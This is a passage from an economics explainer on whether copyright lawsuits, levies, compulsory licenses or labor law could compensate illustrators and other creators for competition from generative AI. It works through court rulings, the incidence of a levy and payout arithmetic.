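Judge Vince Chhabria took the opposite view in *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors sued over the training of Llama. He thought dilution would often make unlicensed training illegal, especially where a model can produce endless substitutes, as with ordinary romance or spy novels. He thought readers of well-known authors were less likely to switch. He still ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered no real evidence of dilution.

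Silicon Canals notes that Alsup's decision survives the settlement but doesn't bind other courts. Chhabria's decision doesn't bind them either. According to Record of Record, Meta still faces claims that it illegally passed on pirated books through file sharing while downloading them, but those claims don't depend on dilution.

Better evidence exists now than the thirteen authors had. For example, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per title fell in most genres of self-published fiction, although Reimers and Waldfogel's findings point the other way. An author would also have to show that the loss came from training on copyrighted books, but a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books might flood the market for romance novels almost as effectively.

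Dilution harms every romance novelist whose readers switch to AI-generated books, whether or not a model trained on her work. A court would award damages only to novelists whose books an AI company copied. A successful claim could raise the price of training data, but a new novelist with no books in the data would still face the competition and receive no payment.

### Who would pay a levy

Some governments are considering compulsory licenses, which let AI companies train on copyrighted work without permission if they pay a set fee. Chaimanowong says the European Union has looked at the idea, partly because separate deals can leave out independent creators. A levy on AI companies' revenue or on each picture they generate would raise money similarly. The cost could fall on AI companies, their customers or their suppliers of computing, depending on how the fee works.

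If a $1 levy on each AI picture raised the price from $5 to $6, the greeting-card company would have little reason to stop buying, because the picture is worth $110 to it. If several AI companies compete and can easily expand, they would pass much of the levy on to customers. At the soda-tax rate, customers would pay 80 cents of the dollar.

A single powerful supplier that already charges the most the card company will pay, however, would have to pay the levy itself. In the last section's example, that limit was $51, so the supplier would lose the sale if it added the $1 levy and charged $52. The levy would fall on AI companies mainly in a market where they were making large profits from each sale.

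Because free chatbots have no price to raise, a charge on each use would fall on investors at first, though the companies might then limit free use or show more advertisements. A charge on revenue would collect nothing directly from free users. Clients could avoid either charge by running an open model on their own computers.

A one-time fee for training data is a fixed cost, like the greeting card's picture, so the company's owners bear it. The same reasoning applies to the Anthropic settlement, which paid for past copying. The people who owned Anthropic when it agreed to pay presumably bore most of the $1.5 billion, while people who bought shares in November 2026 knew about the debt and could pay less for them.

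A large fee could still raise prices later by leaving fewer AI companies in the market, as an access fee reduced the number of card companies in the last section. Established companies may therefore prefer an expensive license if they can afford it and their rivals can't.

### Who would receive it

On any one sale, a levy can either bring back an illustrator's job or raise money for her, but not both. Suppose AI companies pass the levy on in full, and the illustrator would accept $60 for the job, so she has to charge about $71 to cover the marketplace's fee.

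| Levy on each AI picture | What the card company buys | Levy raised | Illustrator is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | AI picture for $6 | $1 | $0 |
| $45 | AI picture for $50 | $45 | $0 |
| $47 | Human picture for $71 | $0 | $60 |

The $47 levy brings back the job but gives the illustrator almost no surplus, since her time is worth $60 in other work. She would gain more from the $45 levy if the money reached her. If other clients have left too and her time is worth only $20, she gains $40 from getting the job back, which is nearly as much as the $45 and doesn't depend on anyone finding her and sending a check.

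Most compensation schemes would pay an individual photographer little. If a levy on image generators raised $100 million and a fund divided it equally among 5 billion pictures in the training data, each picture would earn 2 cents. If all 662 million items in Getty's library counted, Getty would collect about $13 million. A photographer with 2,000 pictures would get $40, or about $13 if Getty received the money and passed on a third. The fund would pay the most to the owners of the largest catalogs, including those that also save money by using AI.

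Paying by volume also invites cheating. Chaimanowong warns that creators could submit many AI-made works to get a bigger share unless the fund can reliably detect them. Dividing the money by how much each work influenced a model's output would avoid this, but measuring influence is expensive, and researchers dispute whether existing methods work.

Chaimanowong proposes that content platforms pay creators, and argues that this could raise the platforms' profits. In his model, AI fills popular subjects with similar pictures and neglects others. Suppose two subjects each have 100 interested viewers, and the number of likes in each is the square root of the product of viewers and pictures. With 100 pictures in each subject, there are 200 likes in total. If AI shifts the balance to 180 pictures in one and 20 in the other, the total falls to about 179. A platform that earns 30 cents per like would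 lose about $6.30. It could spend up to that amount rewarding creators in the neglected subject and be no worse off, provided the rewards restored the balance.

The platform would expect to earn back what it paid for the scheme. But the argument assumes that the clutter hurts the platform. An AI company that sells the tool does not lose revenue when Pixiv fills up with similar pictures, so it has no such reason to pay. Chaimanowong also cites a model by Luo, Manzoor and Yang in which compensation makes creators better off but the platform earns the most by paying none.

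National levies may also fail to reach workers abroad. Most of the freelancers on the marketplace that Liu and colleagues studied live in developing countries, while levies are most likely in Europe and other rich places, where collecting societies mainly pay people who own registered works. A designer in Dhaka who sold logos to European shops would probably not own the copyrights or have a claim on the fund.

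Doctorow prefers labor law to copyright, and he argues in Pluralistic's *Copyright won’t solve creators’ Generative AI problem* that unions have done more than copyright to get artists paid. US antitrust law generally prevents freelancers from agreeing on minimum rates, so they would need a new law to bargain together. Minimum rates would help translators whose agencies would pay more if they had to, but not workers whose clients have a cheap substitute. The greeting-card company would now pay at most $25 for the human picture, so it would still buy the AI one if the minimum rate were $50 or $100.
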